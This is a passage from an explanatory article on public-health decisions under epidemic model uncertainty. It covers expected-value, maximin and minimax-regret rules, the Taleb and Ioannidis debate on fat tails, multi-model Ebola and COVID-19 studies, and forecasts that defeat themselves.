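|---|---|---|---|
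| Logistic | 4,333 | 2,333 | 1,400 |
| Gompertz | 10,080 | 8,080 | 4,848 |
| No early levelling | 40,000 | 38,000 | 22,800 |

The measures are worth taking if K is above about 8,670. The rule concerns *expected* harm, so the official should weight each model by its probability rather than follow only the most likely one, the logistic, which would mean doing nothing. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the measures avert an expected 700 + 1,939 + 2,280 cases, or about 4,920, which is enough to justify them. If the weights are instead 55%, 40% and 5%, the total falls to about 3,850, which is too few.

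The decision depends on the weight given to the least likely model. With the Gompertz model's weight held at 40%, the decision changes when the weight on 40,000 cases passes 5.7%. AIC scores and a few weeks of case counts can't distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance. The size of the extreme scenario matters as much as its weight. If it were 80,000 cases instead of 40,000, the expected number of cases averted would be about 5,050 even at a weight of 5%.

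### Rules that do not need weights

The economist Charles Manski has argued that officials who cannot defend any set of weights should choose without them. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2020) starts with a list of every state of the world that the decision-maker thinks possible. The decision-maker first discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Several actions usually remain, and no rule for choosing among them is best in every state.

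Manski compares three such rules. The first maximises expected welfare, as in the weighted average above. The maximin rule picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's result and the best result achievable in the same state. The table applies the last two rules to the example and treats the burden of the measures as equivalent to 4,000 cases.

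| Final size without new measures | Total loss if officials act | Total loss if they do not | Regret of acting | Regret of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,333 | 4,933 | 2,333 | 2,600 | 0 |
| 10,080 | 7,232 | 8,080 | 0 | 848 |
| 40,000 | 19,200 | 38,000 | 0 | 18,800 |

The measures are the better choice under both rules. The worst loss is 19,200 with the measures and 38,000 without them, and the largest regret is 2,600 with them and 18,800 without. But the maximum spending that each rule would justify differs greatly.

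| Rule | Highest cost at which officials would act |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, 55%, 40% and 5% | 3,850 cases |
| Weighted average, 50%, 40% and 10% | 4,920 cases |
| Minimax regret | 12,100 cases |
| Maximin | 22,800 cases |

Maximin would justify measures whose burden is equivalent to 22,000 cases even if the official were nearly certain that the epidemic was about to end by itself. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also includes the waste if the measures prove unnecessary, which is why Manski has mostly used it.

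But neither maximin nor minimax regret solves the problem of the unlikely model, because without weights their results depend on which scenarios are listed. If the official drops the 40,000-case scenario as too far-fetched, the largest regret of acting (2,600) exceeds the largest regret of not acting (848), and minimax regret switches to doing nothing, although maximin still favours action. Leaving out a scenario because it seems too unlikely is also a judgement about probability, and a cruder one than giving it a low weight.

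Manski also suggests diversifying: different places adopt different policies, and the share under each policy changes as evidence comes in. In the example, adopting the measures in 88% of districts would lower the largest regret from 2,600 to about 2,280, if costs and benefits are proportional to the share of districts. Diversifying works less well for an epidemic than for a portfolio of investments, because districts without measures can infect their neighbours. Comparing places would also provide weaker evidence than a proper experiment. Manski notes that American states chose their own COVID-19 policies rather than being assigned them at random.

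The choice of decision rule is partly ethical, so officials should at least say which one they are using. Berger, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Rational policymaking during a pandemic*, argue that even informal use of decision theory would make policymaking more responsible and transparent. UChicago News' *How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic* adds that explaining the reasons and doubts behind a decision can persuade the public that a leader is acting in good faith.

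### What the right answer is worth

An official who knew the true model would act only if K were 10,080 or 40,000. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the expected net benefit would be 0.4 × 848 + 0.1 × 18,800, or about 2,220 cases. Acting without that knowledge gives 920, so knowing the true model is worth about 1,300 cases. It is worth nearly the same with weights of 55%, 40% and 5%.

For this decision, officials only need to know whether K is above or below 8,670. Once researchers have ruled out the logistic curve, officials should act whether K is 10,080 or 40,000, so learning which is right would not change the decision, even though this is by far the largest disagreement in the example. The difference would matter if officials also had to decide how many hospital beds to build.

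Collecting information takes time, so the 1,300-case benefit has to exceed the harm from the delay. A week of data would do much to show which model is right, because the logistic and Gompertz curves would by then predict clearly different daily counts, both far below the roughly 230 expected if growth stayed at 7%. If measures introduced a week later still averted 60% of the remaining cases, waiting would be better than acting at once by about 970 cases.

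But late measures are likely to work less well. When measures push R below one, the number of cases still to come is roughly proportional to the number of people infected when the measures begin. If the cases that occur despite the measures increase in line with that week's growth in daily cases, waiting is about 130 cases worse than acting at once. The measures would also no longer be worthwhile in the Gompertz scenario. With the backlogs and delays in real reporting, settling the question would probably take longer than a week, which further weakens the case for waiting.

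Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, used the simplest transmission model, with a starting R of 3 and an average infectious period of 14 days, to find when strict measures would most reduce the peak share of the population infectious at once. They assumed that a society could tolerate such measures for only 28 days. Without measures, the peak was about 30%. Ideally timed measures reduced it to under 15%, but the same measures begun a week late barely reduced it.

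Starting measures a week late does more harm than starting a week early because infections grow exponentially. Early in the modelled epidemic, they grow by about 14% a day, so they multiply by about 2.7 in a week. When measures started a week early, cases surged again after the 28 days, but this second surge was slower and smaller than the one that late measures allowed, and it left officials time to correct their mistake. Morris and colleagues recommend measures that are strong, early and, ideally, sustained. They also found that mild long-term measures make bad timing less harmful. Reducing R by a quarter for the whole epidemic would cut a week's growth from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.9.

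Their result applies to measures with a fixed time limit that aim to lower the peak. Health workers who can isolate patients until an outbreak ends, as they try to do with Ebola, have little reason to fear starting too early.

### Precaution and its price

The most heated dispute about extreme outcomes was in 2020, between Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers asked each to publish a post at the same time on whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed. Both then expanded their arguments with co-authors.

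*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argues against forecasting a single number such as K. It relies on Cirillo and Taleb's earlier study of 72 historical epidemics, which found that death tolls have a fat tail. The chance of a toll above x falls roughly as x to the power -α. If α is 1, doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it, so each doubling adds the same amount to the average, and the average grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α was below 1, in which case each doubling adds more than the last. The size of the population limits the real average, but that average still depends almost entirely on catastrophes too rare to appear in most data.

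If that is right, the weighted average in the worked example is unreliable because it omits the scenarios that matter most. Taleb and colleagues conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for such risks. They also reject waiting for better data, arguing that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution.

Part of their argument does not depend on the historical data. Overestimating a growth rate raises a forecast more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If readings of 6%, 7% and 8% at 2,000 cases are equally likely in the Gompertz example, the average K is about 15,900 and the measures avert about 8,350 cases on average, compared with 4,848 for the middle reading alone. Officials who use only a central estimate will therefore tend to underestimate the benefit of acting, even with the right formula.

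*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) stresses how often alarming forecasts have been wrong. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but the state had 896. Forecasts for swine flu in the United Kingdom ranged from 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, but 457 people died. These failures are a good reason to distrust a high forecast, but not to assume the total will be low, because other forecasts have been much too low, including IHME's for the United States in April 2020 and the growth curves for the Congolese Ebola epidemic in 2026.

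They also accuse Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, because historians record famous epidemics and forget small ones. Taleb and colleagues reply that they study extremes deliberately, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar values of α. This is a reasonable defence of their estimate of the tail's shape, although random sampling cannot correct for whole regions with poor records. It does not show how likely a new outbreak is to reach the tail, which depends on how many outbreaks died out while still small. An official choosing between a weight of 5% and one of 10% needs that probability.

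The best argument from Ioannidis and colleagues is that officials who consider extreme outcomes of the disease should also consider extreme outcomes of the measures. Taleb and colleagues compare early action to wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that masks and hand washing resemble seat belts, but that a prolonged lockdown is more like banning all commuting, or paying more for insurance than the house is worth. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, though that figure is also a forecast, open to the same doubts as the epidemic forecasts.

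Suppose there is a 10% chance that the measures in the worked example will do as much harm as 25,000 cases, instead of 4,000. The choice under all three rules then switches from acting to doing nothing. The expected harm from the measures rises to the equivalent of 6,100 cases, more than the 4,920 cases they would be expected to avert. The largest regret from acting rises to 23,600, above the 18,800 for not acting. The maximin choice changes because the worst outcome with the measures is now a loss of 40,200.

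This reversal holds only if officials must accept all of a measure's harms once they begin it. Often they can lift a measure after a few weeks if it proves too harmful, whereas they can't undo infections. Taleb and colleagues point out that early measures also buy time to learn about the disease. Some harms, such as missed vaccinations and delayed cancer treatment, continue after a lockdown ends, so measures are only partly reversible.

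The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accept "better-safe-than-sorry responses" until researchers understand a new disease, and write that an immediate lockdown made sense when 50 million deaths seemed possible. Taleb and colleagues prefer border quarantines, limits on superspreading events and cheap measures such as masks, and describe lockdowns as the result of not having taken those measures earlier.

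The two groups disagree mainly about what should happen as data improve. Ioannidis and colleagues want officials to abandon extreme forecasts once good data make them implausible. Taleb and colleagues argue that better knowledge does not make the tail any thinner. For a particular outbreak, Ioannidis and colleagues have the stronger argument, because researchers who know how a disease spreads and how many people it kills can rule out some outcomes that the history of all epidemics would allow. But the data must be relevant to the outcome being ruled out, and a few weeks of slowing growth do not rule out a large K.

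### When models agree on the measure but not the number

Officials often have to choose between measures, and models may agree on which to use even when their case forecasts differ. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, re-ran 37 published Ebola models, each with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. Projected cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. They then tested five interventions in each model, changing the relevant rate by 30% each time.

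| Intervention | Models that ranked it best |
|---|---|
| Reduce transmission at funerals | 22 |
| Reduce transmission in the community | 10 |
| Reduce the share of patients who die | 3 |
| Reduce transmission in hospitals | 2 |
| Increase hospitalisation | 0 |

Reducing funeral transmission was among the two best options in 29 models, and reducing community transmission in 33, so the rankings were fairly consistent but far from unanimous. Li and colleagues calculated that identifying the right model before choosing an intervention would reduce cases by 11%. Settling which groups and places the model should represent, such as hospitals and funerals, accounted for 82% of that gain. Settling whether the epidemic would be large or small, which was the subject of the public argument over the CDC's 2014 projection, accounted for only 12%.

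The rankings depend on the assumption that each intervention changes its target by 30%. If health workers could halve community transmission while the other interventions stayed at 30%, reducing community transmission would be the best option in 32 models. Li and colleagues also left out costs, and cutting funeral transmission by 30% may cost much more or less than cutting community transmission by the same percentage.

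*Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties*, a follow-up study, adds budgets and costs for three kinds of Ebola intervention and finds that the most effective intervention may not be the best choice given its cost. It also finds that when researchers are unsure about both the epidemic and the effectiveness of interventions, better information could reduce expected cases by more than 50%, compared with the earlier 11%. An official may therefore learn more from a trial of safer burials than from another forecast of K.

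A consistent ranking does not tell officials whether to act at all. In the worked example, all three models agree that the measures reduce cases but disagree about whether the reduction is worth 4,000 cases, and only the size of the epidemic can settle that. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* frames the decision-maker's question as "what is the best course of action?" rather than which model is correct. When doing nothing is one of the possible actions, the answer also depends on the size of the forecast.

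*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for choosing measures when models disagree, which Shea and others had proposed in 2020. Sixteen research groups contributed 17 models of an American county with 100,000 people, 180 reported COVID-19 cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020. The groups projected infections over the next six months under four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces. The organisers gave each group equal weight.

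| Reopening rule | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of their peak | About 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The models generally ranked the rules in the same order on health outcomes, with longer closures doing better, but their projected numbers of infections varied widely. Most individual models also gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow, typically covering less than half of the uncertainty in the combined forecast.

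Shea and colleagues found no rule that reduced closures without harming health, but the medians suggest how an official might choose. If the official considers a day of closure less harmful than about 140 infections, staying closed does the least total harm. Between about 140 and 250 infections, the 5% rule is best, and above that, reopening at once is best. Waiting two weeks after the peak is never the best option. A model with the same ranking but half as many infections would halve those thresholds, so an official who equated a day of closure with 100 infections would move from staying closed to the 5% rule. Agreement on the ranking is therefore enough to settle the choice only if the official disregards the harm of closure.

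In the first round, the groups disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under six months of closure because some counted from different dates. Officials could easily have mistaken this misunderstanding for scientific doubt, but an anonymous comparison of the results and a discussion cleared it up before the second round.

### Weighting models by recent accuracy

Weighting all models equally is simple, but it favours whichever idea appears in the most models. Three curves that are all effectively logistic, like those fitted to Hubei in February 2020, would together get three times the weight of a single model built on a different idea. An alternative is to give more weight to models that have recently performed well.

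*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* tests this on three American waves. The researchers combined ten models: four growth curves, two transmission models and four statistical methods that extend recent trends. They weighted the models using algorithms adapted from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithms give more weight to models that match recent counts, but keep some on the others in case conditions change.

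| Method | Average error score (lower is better) | Counts inside 95% range | Average width of range, in daily cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive weighting | 24,439 | 90.8% | 204,000 |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 76.3% | 116,000 |
| Best single model | 25,152 | 52.6% | 54,000 |

Adaptive weighting improved the average score by less than 4% over equal weights and did better in only six of twelve settings. Its forecast ranges contained the actual counts more often, partly because they were much wider. The best single model was simple exponential smoothing, which projects a weighted average of recent counts without using any epidemic theory.

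These forecasts covered only 5 to 30 days, so they don't test estimates of K. The algorithms also scored models by how well they reproduced past counts, and the logistic and Gompertz curves in the worked example are nearly identical between 1,000 and 2,000 cases. Adaptive weighting would barely change their weights until the curves separated, and by then the best time to act might have passed.

Evaluations of other short-term forecasts are not much more encouraging. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases by 24 teams. Combined forecasts did best, but 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the actual counts while three of the waves were growing, which is when officials most need to decide on stronger measures. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of the models failed to beat the assumption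 that cases would stay the same, and that combining models gave no consistent advantage. The two studies measured accuracy differently, which may explain why they disagree about combined forecasts.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the epidemic it describes. Suppose officials in the worked example receive a forecast of 40,000 cases, introduce the measures and end up with 17,200. The forecast looks wrong because it is more than twice the final count, but it correctly described what would have happened without the measures. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the same process without official action, when a dire prediction frightens people into changing their behaviour.

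Taleb and colleagues conclude that no one can judge such forecasts by their later accuracy. Their example is Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that the United States could reach 100,000 infections a day, which they read as a statement of the consequences of inaction. Similarly, *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance published in 2025, describes its projections as a way to inform planning and motivate action, not to predict exact outcomes.

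Ioannidis and colleagues call it a "slippery, defensive path" to credit strict measures with the whole gap between forecast and outcome. They have a point, because a forecaster could use this defence after any overestimate. If the epidemic in the example ended at about 5,000 cases after officials acted, the final count alone could not show whether the measures had worked. The Gompertz forecast of 10,080 cases could have been right, since the measures would have reduced that total to about 5,230. The logistic forecast of 4,333 could also have been nearly right, with the measures achieving nothing.

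Timing can rule out some of these claims, because a forecast cannot have caused a decline that began before it was published, as Liberia's did in 2014. Cases reported in the first week or two after publication mostly reflect infections that had already occurred, so a forecast can be tested against them even if it later changes behaviour.

Low forecasts can also be self-defeating, because people may relax when an official curve shows the epidemic ending. More people then fall ill, which is worse than the embarrassment a forecaster suffers when a high forecast defeats itself.

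Researchers can test a longer projection if they state its conditions in advance and then find places where those conditions held. Shea and colleagues identified 84 American counties that were about the size of the modelled county and kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until 15 November 2020. The median county had 48 COVID-19 deaths over the six months, compared with a projected median of 73 for a county that stayed closed. The middle half of the counties had 27 to 71 deaths, and the middle half of the projected range ran from 12 to 228. The projection was somewhat high and its range was very wide, but the outcome was well within that range.

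This test covers only the closed scenario, and counties that stayed closed may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how careful their residents were. The test also needs a condition that someone can check, such as "workplaces stay closed until 15 November". The assumption behind a fitted K, "growth keeps slowing as it has so far", doesn't qualify because it merely restates the forecast. Frequent policy changes make matching places harder to find. They also make forecasts less accurate, as Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) found in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*. Researchers can partly allow for policy changes by publishing projections for several policies and later scoring the one closest to what officials did.
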